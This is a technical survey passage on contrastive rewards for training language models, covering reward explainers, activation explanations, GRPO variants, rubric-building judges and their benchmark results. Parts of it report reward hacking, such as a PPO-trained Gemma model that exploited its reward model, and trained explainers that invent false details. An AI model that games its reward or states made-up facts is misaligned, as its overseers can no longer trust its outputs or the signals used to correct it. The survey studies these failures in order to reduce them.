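In work on explanations, the target can be a response instead of an image. A reward model scores responses without giving reasons, so *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest some. The language model reads a prompt, the response that the reward model scored higher (the target) and the one it scored lower (the foil). It then names behaviours that might explain the difference in score, such as answering the question directly before adding context.

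Training tests each proposed behaviour in four steps:

- A language model checks that the behaviour is clear in the target and absent or much weaker in the foil. Behaviours that the responses share drop out.
- An editing model adds the behaviour to the foil and removes it from the target, changing as little else as possible.
- The reward model scores both edited responses. The foil's score should rise and the target's should fall.
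- Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples, and an equal number that don't become the rejected ones. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on such pairs, makes the preferred ones more likely.

For the question "Why can cattle fly?", adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the foil raised the foil's score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct answer from the start of the target to a later position lowered the target's score from 7.06 to 5.75.

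Training uses the foil, since the explainer reads it and the tests edit it, but the training signal does not measure how much better an explanation fits the target than the foil. A judge makes that comparison during evaluation, rating from 0 to 2 how well the explanations separate the responses. In another test, the judge sees one explanation and both responses in random order, and must pick the response the explanation favours.

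For one reward model, DPO raised the share of correct picks from 73.6% to 91.6% and the separation rating from 1.32 to 1.64. The share of explanations that passed both editing tests rose from 32.3% to 48.4%, so even after DPO, fewer than half named a behaviour that moved the score both ways. If only the target uses a numbered list, a reward based only on picking the target would give full credit to the explanation "uses a numbered list", even if lists don't affect the reward model's score.

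The editing tests are lenient too, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits raised and lowered scores at random, a quarter of explanations would pass both tests. He and colleagues rate the quality of random edits but don't report how often they pass, so the right baseline for the 48.4% is unknown. The improvement still looks reliable, because three training runs with another reward model gave 42.9%, 44.5% and 44.1%, all at least 5 points above the score for GPT-4o's explanations.

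He and colleagues also used the explanations to make harder training pairs for the reward models. They took the response that people had rejected and made it superficially more appealing, for example by padding it or polishing its style. Another model call checked that it was still worse than the preferred response. Fine-tuning on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary ones raised accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2% to 77.8% for one reward model and to 78.7% for another. The same amount of ordinary data gave 74.8% and 76.2%, so more than half of each gain came from additional training rather than from the harder pairs. Still, written negatives helped here, whereas those in the captioning study did harm. The negatives here imitated features that the reward model actually overrated, and the check removed any that were not worse than the preferred response.

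### Explaining activations, and inventing details

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder method explains a language model's internal activations. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text. The reward is the negative squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction, so it involves no distractor.

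Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained this method on three open models and used distractors only to evaluate it. They built 658 pairs of similar source texts that give different answers to the same question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", for example, disagree about who lent the book. A judge answers from an explanation alone, without the source:

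separation = log p(correct answer | matching explanation) − log p(correct answer | explanation of the paired text)

An explanation that mentions only a loan scores zero. During training, the separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats, so the explanations came to contain more specific information.

Most of the rise came from the paired explanation making the correct answer less likely. This need not mean the explanations are misleading, since an explanation of Bob's loan should point to Bob even when the correct answer is someone else. The imbalance is also partly arithmetic. The judge starts at a probability of one in two, so the matching explanation can add at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the loss from the other explanation has no limit. If every explanation led the judge to its own text's answer with a probability of 0.8, the gain would be 0.47 nats and the loss 0.92.

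Invented details became more common at the same time. A second judge compared each claim with the source text. After training, between 78% and 84% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one source, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, among other names. A false name can still help the reconstructor if it shows that the text is about a person's real name.

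Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reward depends only on the average of the activations an explanation allows. Suppose the activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. An explanation that rules out up and down is informative, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the explanation gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards the explanation for helping a model remove it. Ruling out up and down makes the noise easier to remove, and the explanation gets a reward of about log 2 nats.

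| Model and reward | Questions about the source answered correctly (%) | Unsupported or contradicted claims (%) | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, distance | 79.7 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, distance | 84.2 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, distance | 77.5 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
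| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced invented claims by 9 to 17 points, and the judge answered questions about the source about as well as before. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification got 2 points worse for Qwen and 4 points worse for Apertus. Most claims were still unsupported, because neither reward compares the text with the source.

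Putting the paired texts into the reward would probably not fix this. Under the distance reward, separation and invented details increased together, and a false detail in the description of only one text increases the separation from its neighbour as much as a true one. Keeping descriptions accurate as well as distinctive requires a separate check against the source, much as the 2018 captioning rewards needed CIDEr to keep the text readable.

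## Comparing a completion with other completions in RLHF and RLVR

A reward can also compare a completion with another completion to the same prompt, without changing the answer, the context or the target. RLHF does this before policy training starts, when the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of completions.

### Preference pairs fix only differences in reward

The reward model gives each completion in a pair a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns the difference into a probability:

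p(first preferred) = sigmoid(r(first) − r(second))

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

This loss is the log-sigmoid reward with its sign reversed and the rejected completion in the distractor's place. If the preferred completion scores 2.3 and the rejected one 0.1, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.90. Scores of 102.3 and 100.1 give the same probability and loss. Any number that depends only on the prompt can be added to both scores without changing the loss, so the preference data can't determine that number. So a completion that scores 3 on the beriberi question isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1 on a request for a poem.

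The rejected completion also differs from a distractor because it is only the worse of two completions, which may both be right or both be wrong.

### Subtracting the score of a baseline response

The name "contrastive rewards" belonged in 2024 to a method that tries to remove this arbitrary level. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sample several completions to every training prompt from the starting model, before reinforcement learning begins. The reward model scores these baseline completions, and the policy's reward is

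reward = r(completion) − mean of r(baseline completions)

They train with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, instead of averaging rewards over a group of completions as GRPO does. A completion's advantage is roughly its reward minus the critic's prediction.

Shen and colleagues argue that the subtraction reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and the reward model wrongly accepts a bad completion with probability c₀ and wrongly rejects a good one with probability c₁. If a share p of the policy's completions and a share q of the baseline completions are good, then

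average plain reward = c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁) × p

average contrastive reward = (1 − c₀ − c₁) × (p − q)

The factor (1 − c₀ − c₁) shrinks when the reward model makes more errors, but it multiplies p in both lines, so plain rewards already have this property. The subtraction removes only terms that don't depend on the policy.

The main experiments used a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared this model's completions with those of a model trained by ordinary PPO, and people decided cases where GPT-4 found a tie or gave inconsistent verdicts.

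| Task | Contrastive reward better (%) | Tie (%) | PPO better (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 32.4 | 52.9 | 14.7 | 17.7 |
| Helpful dialogue | 58.0 | 7.0 | 35.0 | 23.0 |
| Summaries | 59.0 | 13.0 | 31.0 | 28.0 |
| Safety questions | 36.7 | 32.7 | 30.6 | 6.1 |

Shen and colleagues describe this as a margin of about 20%. Two of the rows look unreliable. The figures for summaries add up to 103%, and the row for helpful dialogue is identical to the paper's result against a different method, DPO, on summaries. Elsewhere the paper gives 48.0% wins and 29.5% losses for helpful dialogue, a difference of 18.5 percentage points. The dialogue and summary rows are based on only about a hundred prompts each.

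The other evaluations are mixed. One outside reward model scored the new method's response above PPO's in 54.4% of dialogues, and another did so in 77.2%. In a separate run with a Mistral model, the new method scored 6.90 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and PPO scored 6.88. The clearest gain in that run was on prompts designed to elicit dangerous answers, which succeeded 4.3% of the time instead of 11.6%. The lead over PPO grew with more baseline completions per prompt, from about 3 points on both helpful dialogue and summaries with one completion to 18.5 points on dialogue and 28 on summaries with five.

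Part of the gain may have come from a rescaling step. Subtracting the baseline lowers the average reward, so Shen and colleagues multiply the result to restore the original average. If the plain reward averages 4 and the contrastive one averages 1, every difference in reward between completions becomes four times as large, while the penalty for drifting from the starting model stays the same. Scaling up the plain reward would have a similar effect. The multiplier is also unstable at the start of training, when the policy still equals the starting model and the contrastive reward averages about zero.

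A baseline completion differs from a distractor because it can be correct. If the starting model already answers "thiamine" every time, the method compares right answers with right answers. The baseline score is also the same for every completion to a prompt, so it cancels out under GRPO. It can matter under PPO, but a perfect critic would make it redundant by predicting the prompt's usual reward, which is subtracted anyway. A real critic has to learn that usual reward for each prompt, and subtracting the baseline leaves it less to learn.

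Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, put the difference through a sigmoid:

reward = sigmoid(r(completion) − r(baseline completion))

The sigmoid of the difference between the reward model's scores for the two completions is the Bradley–Terry probability that the policy's completion is preferred to the baseline one. The baseline no longer cancels exactly under GRPO, because the sigmoid compresses large differences more than small ones.

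Training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO on the plain reward led to reward hacking. The trained model's length-corrected win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 was only 0.1%, compared with 70.8% with the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues did not test the 2024 subtraction, but subtracting the running mean of all rewards and dividing by their spread gave a win rate of 0.03%, so centring alone evidently didn't prevent the hacking. A baseline completion isn't essential, since rescaling rewards between their running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%. The sigmoid had less effect under GRPO, which Fu and colleagues take as a sign that much of its benefit comes from stabilising the critic.

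### GRPO as right completions against wrong ones

GRPO makes its comparisons within the group, so it needs no stored baseline. With groups of two, Vojnovic and Yun show, it maximises the chance that a completion from the new policy beats one from the old policy. For larger groups with right-or-wrong rewards, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) rewrites the GRPO objective, leaving out the drift penalty, as a contrast:

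objective for a prompt = √(p(1 − p)) × (average score of right completions − average score of wrong completions)

Here p is the share of completions that are right. In the beriberi group, one completion out of four is right, so p is 0.25 and the square root is 0.43. The right completion gets a weight of +0.43, and the three wrong ones split −0.43 equally, at −0.14 each. These weights are the advantages, +1.73 and −0.58, divided by the group size.

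The paper makes two criticisms of this objective. The first concerns the score, which is the average over tokens of

probability under the new policy / probability under the policy that wrote the completion

with a limit on how far the ratio can count. This measures how much the probabilities have changed since sampling, not how high they are. Suppose the tokens of a right completion go from a probability of 0.50 to 0.55, and those of a wrong one from 0.90 to 0.85. The gap between the scores grows from 0 to 0.16, but the wrong completion's tokens are still far more probable.

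The second criticism is that every right completion in a group gets the same weight, and so does every wrong one. A plausible argument for riboflavin is therefore penalised as much as an absurd one for granite. Sampling partly corrects this, because the policy's more frequent mistakes appear more often in the group. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also observes that right completions get equal weight, and concludes that GRPO doesn't favour any particular way of dividing the policy's probability among them.

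ConSPO, the paper's replacement, scores each completion by its average token log-probability under the current policy. It then applies InfoNCE, with each right completion as the true item and all the wrong ones in the group as negatives. The resulting weights depend on the scores. A right completion gets more weight when the wrong ones are nearly as probable, and for two wrong completions

weight of first / weight of second = e^((score of first − score of second) / τ)

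where τ is a temperature that controls how sharply the weights differ.

| Model | GRPO, average (%) | ConSPO, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40.0 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 30.3 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.1 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.2 | 63.0 |

ConSPO had a higher average score than GRPO on every model, and on the smallest model it also beat the best of six other methods by 1.6 points. The averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks, or four for the 3B model, and each method's score comes from its best checkpoint.

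The gain is fairly convincing, but the explanation is less so. The experiments use a temperature of 10, which makes the weights nearly equal again. If the tokens of one wrong completion have a typical probability of 0.8 and those of another 0.4, their scores differ by 0.69, and the first gets only 7% more weight. Much smaller temperatures would separate near misses from obvious failures, but they gave worse results in the paper's experiments.

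At a temperature of 10, ConSPO mainly changes the weight of whole prompts. When the scores are nearly equal, InfoNCE weights a prompt by about n / (n + 1), where n is the number of wrong completions.

| Wrong completions out of 8 | GRPO weight | ConSPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

GRPO gives the same weight to a prompt with one wrong completion and a prompt with seven, whereas ConSPO gives the harder prompt 1.75 times the weight. This may be why InfoNCE scored 1.7 points higher than a plain difference of log-probabilities on the 1.5B model (44.4% against 42.7%). Running GRPO with the prompt weights in the right-hand column would test this explanation.

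The plain difference of log-probabilities was already 2.7 points better than GRPO. The first criticism can explain only part of this gain, because the two scores move the parameters in the same direction on the first update after sampling, when every ratio equals 1. They diverge only with further updates on the same completions.

ConSPO also subtracts a small offset from the score of each right completion, so that training keeps separating completions that it already ranks correctly. The offset rises to 0.01, which is 0.001 after dividing by the temperature, so it can change a weight by at most 0.00025. Removing the offset lowered the average by 0.3 points and holding it constant lowered the average by 0.5, but differences this small are probably noise between runs.

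### ReNCE: selecting prompts with enough errors

*ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) also contrasts each right completion with all the wrong ones in its group. A completion's score is 0.1 times the log of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, plus an offset if it is wrong. The ratio cancels much of the effect of length. But all ratios are 1 at the start of an update, so the score doesn't initially distinguish a probable mistake from an improbable one. The offset is 0.45 for a wrong answer in the required format and 0.5 for one that isn't, so training pushes down the worse completion slightly more, which is the reverse of concentrating on near misses.

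Qwen3-4B, trained on mathematics, averaged 63.0% across six benchmarks with ReNCE, 60.3% with GRPO and 61.8% with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that discards groups with equal rewards. ReNCE scored 9 points higher than GRPO on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, but 5 points lower on the 2025 problems.

One ablation suggests that noise can shift the average by nearly 2 points. When Zhang and Stratos replaced the variable offset with a constant one, the average fell to 61.2%, while the run without an offset scored 62.9%. These runs should score almost the same, because a constant cancels if it applies to all completions and changes scores by at most 0.05 if it applies only to wrong ones. ReNCE's lead over DAPO is smaller than the gap between these runs, and its lead over GRPO is not much larger.

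The choice of prompts had a bigger effect. ReNCE trains only on prompts for which at most half of the eight completions are right, and permanently drops those for which more than 80% are right. When it accepted any group with both right and wrong completions, its average fell to 58.9%, below GRPO's. DAPO scored about the same with either rule. Zhang and Stratos suggest that groups with few errors contain too few wrong completions for an explicit contrast to work well. They saw training improve at first and then diverge.

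The choice of alternatives also mattered. Adding the other correct completions to the denominator, so that correct completions were compared with one another, lowered the score from 62.9% to 60.6%. Comparing completions in pairs gave 60.2%.

As defined in the paper, ReNCE treats the completions with the highest reward in the group as right. A wrong answer earns 0.1 if it is in the required format and 0 otherwise. In a group with no right answers, the correctly formatted wrong ones can therefore be treated as right, and the update makes them more likely. A designer who copies the method should also require the highest-reward completions to be correct.

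### CLIPO: resemblance to another right completion

ConSPO and ReNCE replace the GRPO objective. Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CLIPO*, keep it and add a contrastive reward for right completions. They average the policy's internal activations over the completion and pass the result through a small trained layer, which gives a vector. For each right completion they pick another right one at random and compute InfoNCE, using the similarity between vectors as the fit:

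reward = 1 + the larger of (0.2 × log p(picking the other right completion)) and −0.5

A correct completion thus earns between 0.5 and 1, and more when it resembles another correct completion and differs from the wrong ones. Cui and colleagues reason that sound solutions share a logic while errors vary, so a completion that reaches "thiamine" through a muddled argument should look different from the other correct completions.

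| Training | School arithmetic and general questions, 3B model (%) | Competition mathematics, 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.13 | 42.25 |
| GRPO with CLIPO | 63.26 | 43.60 |
| DAPO | 62.84 | 42.85 |
| DAPO with CLIPO | 62.97 | 44.05 |

CLIPO raised the average score for all four training methods that Cui and colleagues tried. This consistency is encouraging, but the gains were small, between 0.1 and 1.4 points. The largest gain on a single test in these runs was 5.4 points, for DAPO on the 2025 AIME problems, though DAPO also lost 1 point on another set of AIME problems. Freezing the small layer removed more than two thirds of the gain over GRPO, and raising the temperature removed all of it.

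The averages also don't show whether CLIPO rewards shared logic or shared wording. Correct completions that open with the same stock phrases will also resemble one another, and an unusual but sound argument will earn less than a conventional one. Cui and colleagues want completions to converge on a consensus, but that could be a drawback in open-ended tasks.

The term has less effect as correct completions become more common, because the other correct ones are also in the denominator. If ten correct completions all resemble one another, the chance of picking the chosen partner is at best one in nine, and the reward is at most 0.56. A correct completion that resembles none of the others gets 0.5, so the reward barely distinguishes the two cases. Cui and colleagues also tried a version that counts all the correct completions together, which avoids this problem, but it gained only 0.5 points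 over GRPO, compared with 1.1 for the original.

### When the policy's own errors run out

A policy's own wrong completions are convenient negatives because they need no extra generation, reflect mistakes the policy makes, and change as it improves. If the policy often confuses thiamine with riboflavin, the sampled group will contain completions with that mistake. The checker has already marked these completions wrong, but a rule-based checker may also reject "vitamin B1" when the reference is "thiamine", which puts a correct answer among the negatives. A method that concentrates on the most probable wrong completions would push hardest against such an answer.

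The wrong solution used for comparison doesn't always contain the same error as the completion being scored. *RLCSD* (2026) computes token scores much as CEPO does, by showing the policy a right solution and then a wrong one. Right solutions tend to follow a few standard strategies, but wrong ones fail in many ways. For right completions, the overall signal had the correct sign 98.9% of the time. For wrong completions paired with the least similar error, the signal had the wrong sign about half the time, so training would have encouraged those completions. Using a judge to find a matching error was too expensive, so *RLCSD* averages over several wrong solutions instead.

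A group must also contain both right and wrong completions. If the policy answers a question correctly half the time, eight completions will almost certainly include both. The chance falls to 57% at a 90% success rate and 8% at 99%, and it is the same at 10% and 1%, respectively. ConSPO discards groups that are all right or all wrong, and CLIPO adds its reward only when a group has at least two right completions and one wrong one.

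In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that had become too good for its training data. They kept only mathematics problems that the starting model had solved eight times out of eight, and put two wrong completions into each group of eight whose completions were all correct. The table compares three ways of making the wrong completions, along with a control that adds rewards of zero to the calculation without adding any text. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

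| What supplies the contrast | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain GRPO) | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Right solution with its final answer replaced | 27.70 | 33.38 |
| Start of a solution, continued to a chosen wrong answer | 30.29 | 37.31 |
| Whole wrong solution, written by the policy on request | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Two zero rewards, no text | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| Three zero rewards, no text | 30.70 | 35.87 |

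The advantages may explain why replacing the final answer did worse than doing nothing. With six right completions and two wrong ones, each right completion gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so the total upward and downward pushes are equal. If the wrong completions contain the same sound reasoning as the right ones, the pushes on that reasoning roughly cancel, leaving mostly noise. If the wrong completions instead contain faulty reasoning, the update can make that reasoning less likely.

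The zero rewards make every right completion more likely without showing the policy any error. This hurt the 4B model, so the benefit of the written errors can't come only from reinforcing right answers more. The evidence is weaker on the 1.7B model, where three zeros came within a point of the best result. The method also helped less on Llama-3.1-8B, where the average rose from 24.97% to 25.63% and accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by 5 points. When only some of the training problems were saturated, the method beat GRPO by 1.8 to 3.1 points.

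An all-wrong group is harder to fix using only its own completions, because the policy has no right one to learn from. A supplied reference and distractor can still provide a signal, because their margin doesn't depend on the other completions. If all eight completions are wrong, a likelihood margin between thiamine and riboflavin still scores the closer ones higher, and if all eight are right, it still scores the polished-rice explanation above a bare guess. In the closest test of such a graded reward, Yang and colleagues added a reward model's score to correctness on the saturated problems. This gained 0.7 points over GRPO on the smaller model and 1.5 on the larger, less than the written errors did.

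## Judges and rubrics built from better and worse answers

The reward model that Yang and colleagues added to saturated groups scored each completion without giving a reason. A judge follows written instructions, so a designer can introduce contrast through what the judge compares or the criteria it uses.

### Three questions for a judge

Suppose the reference is thiamine, the distractor is riboflavin, and a completion hedges by saying "Beriberi comes from a lack of a B vitamin, either thiamine or riboflavin." Whether this answer earns a reward depends on what the judge is asked.

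A designer can show the judge only the reference and ask whether the completion agrees with it. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. One judge splits the reference into claims and checks that the completion covers each of them, and its instructions cover nothing else in the completion. It would accept the hedge because it mentions thiamine. Another judge splits the completion into claims and looks for each one in the reference. It would catch riboflavin, but with a one-word reference it would also mark down a true remark about polished rice.

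A designer can instead show the judge two completions and ask which is better. The hedge should beat a completion that answers "riboflavin" and lose to one that answers "thiamine", so its reward depends on which completion it is compared with.

In the remaining arrangement, the judge receives one completion and both answers, unlabelled and in random order, and chooses the answer that the completion supports. The difference between the judge's log-probabilities for the two choices is the margin used in the earlier sections. The table gives illustrative verdicts, with those of the coverage judge in the first column.

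| Completion | Reference alone | Against a completion that answers riboflavin | Against a completion that answers thiamine | Probability that the judge picks thiamine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers thiamine | Accept | Win | Even | 0.95 |
| Hedged | Accept | Win | Lose | 0.50 |
| Answers riboflavin | Reject | Even | Lose | 0.05 |

Only the last column gives the hedge a margin of zero regardless of the other completions. But as with any margin, a rambling completion can score as well as a clear one. A completion that answers "vitamin C" supports neither option, so the judge needs to be able to answer "neither". A judge that knows the cause of beriberi may pick thiamine even when the completion is vague. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt makes this less likely.

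The correct and wrong answers should be equally visible to the judge. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), four judges assessed values in tool calls but were given only the first 1,000 characters of the record. When this cutoff removed the correct entry but left a wrong one, they scored the correct value above the wrong one only 27 to 40% of the time.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) offers a way to test a judge that checks coverage. Its test bank has 15 questions with ten checklist elements each, and every element has a distractor written for it on the same subtopic. When a test answer omits an element, the distractor replaces it 65% of the time, so a judge that rewards length or topic can't tell the distractor from the element. In the paper's worked example, the judge rejected the distractor but wrongly credited the answer with mentioning an expansion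 valve.

### Criteria from a preferred and a rejected response

Open-ended prompts often have no reference, so designers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. A model can write the rubric from the prompt alone, but this may make the judge less accurate than having no rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested this on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs. GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% with a rubric written from the prompt alone and 66.8% with a rubric written by a model that had also seen sample responses. Llama 3.1 405B was slightly less accurate even with a rubric informed by sample responses (56.0%) than with no rubric (57.4%).

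Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, show the rubric writer which response people preferred. Their procedure has four steps:

- Collect pairs of better and worse responses. Most come from existing preference data, but for science and medicine two reward models rank new responses, so those preferences are already a model's opinion.
- Show GPT-4.1-Mini the prompt and both responses, labelled "chosen" and "rejected". It writes hard rules, which restate the prompt's explicit requirements, and principles, which describe what made the chosen response better. Every principle has to be general, and the instructions forbid criteria that mention particular facts, names or topics.
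- Have a model compare the two responses again with the rubric in its prompt. Keep the rubric only if the verdict reproduces the known preference.
- Train one model to write such rubrics from the prompt alone, and another to compare two responses using the rubric.

The trained rubric writer does not receive the responses that the judge will compare. It can only learn from the training examples which criteria tend to matter for which prompts.

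With 8-billion-parameter models, this system averaged 70.1% on a collection of preference tests. The best of the similar-sized reward models averaged 61.7%, and the same base model without the training averaged 57.7%. A majority vote over five judgments raised the system's score to 73.0%. Liu, Xu and colleagues credit the 12.4-point gain over the base model to contrastive generation and filtering. But the base model had no fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the contrast from the benefit of imitating stronger models.

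The filter removes rubrics that lead the judge to the wrong response, but a rubric with no useful content still passes whenever the judge would have been right without it. The paper lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge for building the data, and that model averaged 64.9% on the same tests with no rubric.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, found signs of such idle criteria. When they deleted criteria at random from existing rubric data and retrained a reward model, its accuracy stayed within half a point of 95.65%. Their own method aims for fewer, more specific criteria. A model first profiles each response on the qualities that matter for the prompt. For every judgment, it must quote the response and cite the relevant requirement. A teacher model then compares the two profiles and writes a short rubric that explains the preference. Finally, the method applies the same kind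 of filter.

The rubric writer was trained on only 3,000 examples. Unlike the one in OpenRubrics, it reads both responses each time the judge is used. The ablation compares three ways of judging with Qwen3-8B.

| Method | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | RMB (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Rubric written in one step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
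| Rubric written from the two profiles | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the profiles, since fine-tuning the judge as well raised the average only to 87.0%. The gain is largest on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers correct content to attractive style. This result is better evidence for contrast than the OpenRubrics comparison, because here the other rubrics also came from a trained writer.

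A rubric writer that sees both responses can do much of the judging itself. In one case, the prompt asked for an executive summary of a company, and the rejected response was a long report that broke off mid-sentence. The rubric reasonably required a complete summary, but it also prohibited headings and bullet points, which the prompt had not. Both criteria lead to the right choice here, but the second would penalise a good summary that used headings.

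### A teacher's response against the policy's own

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's own response as the worse answer and a stronger teacher model's response as the better one. Content that the teacher includes and the policy omits becomes a criterion, so the rubric targets what the policy currently gets wrong. The rubric also covers the prompt's explicit requirements and the content that both responses share.

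QUBRIC and OpenRubrics treat concrete facts in opposite ways. OpenRubrics would turn a difference between two beriberi answers into a general principle, such as "supports its claim with relevant evidence". QUBRIC asks for a criterion that contains the fact itself, such as "states that polishing rice removes the vitamin", which a judge can check without knowing any medicine. When four judges were compared with a fifth, agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.72 on criteria that contained the needed knowledge and 0.61 on criteria that left it to the judge. But only 59 of the 5,386 judgments used criteria that left the knowledge to the judge.

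Because specific criteria need specific questions, QUBRIC rewrites broad prompts as scenarios built around points from the teachers' answers. It keeps the scenarios on which the policy meets 20 to 50% of the criteria. A criterion that every completion fails adds nothing to the GRPO advantages. When a model narrowed one prompt without the teachers' points, the new prompt asked for a figure from a particular medical guideline, and none of the six resulting criteria separated four sampled responses. The version built from the teachers' points produced thirteen criteria, and ten of them separated the responses.

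During training, a judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

reward = 0.3 × weighted share of general criteria met + 0.7 × weighted share of the prompt's criteria met

Suppose the beriberi rubric has two critical criteria, each with weight 3, for naming thiamine and explaining the role of rice, and an optional one with weight 1 for describing the symptoms. A completion that names thiamine and describes the symptoms, but doesn't explain the role of rice, scores 4/7 on the prompt's criteria. If it also meets all the general criteria, its reward is 0.70.

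The 32-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 71.0 to 76.5 on ArenaHard's difficult prompts and from 51.6 to 58.9 on creative writing. When the rubric writer saw only the teacher's response, the scores were 71.1 and 53.9, so the gain on difficult prompts disappeared without the contrast. The contrast made almost no difference on two other tests of instruction following.

The size of the measured benefit depends on the judge. After the original judge was retired, Zhang, Feng and colleagues repeated some comparisons with a newer one, and the gain on difficult prompts shrank from 5.5 points to 2.6. The scores without the contrast come from the older judge, so they may also overstate the contrast's effect.

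### Plausible but inferior probes

A rejected response can be so poor that almost any criterion separates it from the chosen one. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, look for closer alternatives. They build a shared bank of about a thousand criteria from preference data and learn how much each should count:

margin = sum over criteria of (relevance to the prompt × learned weight × verdict)

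The verdict compares the two responses on one criterion and ranges from −1.25 to 1.25. If a criterion with relevance 0.6 and weight 2 fully favours the chosen response, it adds 1.25 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.5 to the margin. If another with relevance 0.4 and weight 1 fully favours the rejected response, it subtracts 1.25 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.5, leaving a margin of 1. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)).

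After each round, the method finds the pairs with small or negative margins. For each pair, a model reads the chosen response and writes a probe, a response that looks plausible but is worse in at least one substantive way. For beriberi, a probe might explain the polished-rice evidence well but wrongly name riboflavin as the missing vitamin. The method compares the probes with the original rejected response, keeps the one with the smallest margin, and uses the resulting pair to find further criteria.

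RubricBench is a set of 1,147 response pairs whose surface features often mislead judges. The table shows accuracy on it with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

| Source of the criteria | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Written by the judge for each prompt | 59.0 |
| Support Vector Rubrics | 82.8 |
| Same, without probes | 79.0 |
| Same, asking what makes a good response instead of what separates two | 73.5 |
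| Same, with equal weights for the selected criteria | 64.3 |
| Written by people for each prompt | 83.1 |

The probes add 3.8 points, or about 44 pairs. Learning the weights matters much more, which suggests that many criteria in the bank are useful only when weighted properly. On three broader benchmarks, the method averaged 87.2%, against 87.0% for the same judge without a rubric, so its advantage seems specific to pairs with misleading surface features.

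Sun and colleagues assume each probe is worse than the chosen response because the model was instructed to write a worse one. But a model can fail to follow that instruction, and a probe as good as the chosen response would tend to have a small margin. Picking the probe with the smallest margin therefore favours mislabelled probes. Separately checking that each probe is worse would take little extra work.

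### When the difference is incidental

Every method in this section infers criteria from differences between responses, and two responses usually differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality. The consistency filter can't detect criteria based on these irrelevant differences, because they can reproduce the preference on a pair as well as a sound criterion would. For example, "gives thorough detail" will do so if the chosen response happens to be longer.

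OpenRubrics responds by requiring every principle to be general. This keeps out criteria that apply to only one topic, but it can also turn an accidental difference in length into a principle that sounds reasonable. *C2* (2026), which also trains a rubric writer on contrasts, reports that 12.5% of its rubrics contained irrelevant criteria, compared with 26.3% for the base model. But it notes that the rubric writer sometimes adds requirements beyond the prompt to distinguish the answers more clearly, as CDRRM did with the headings.

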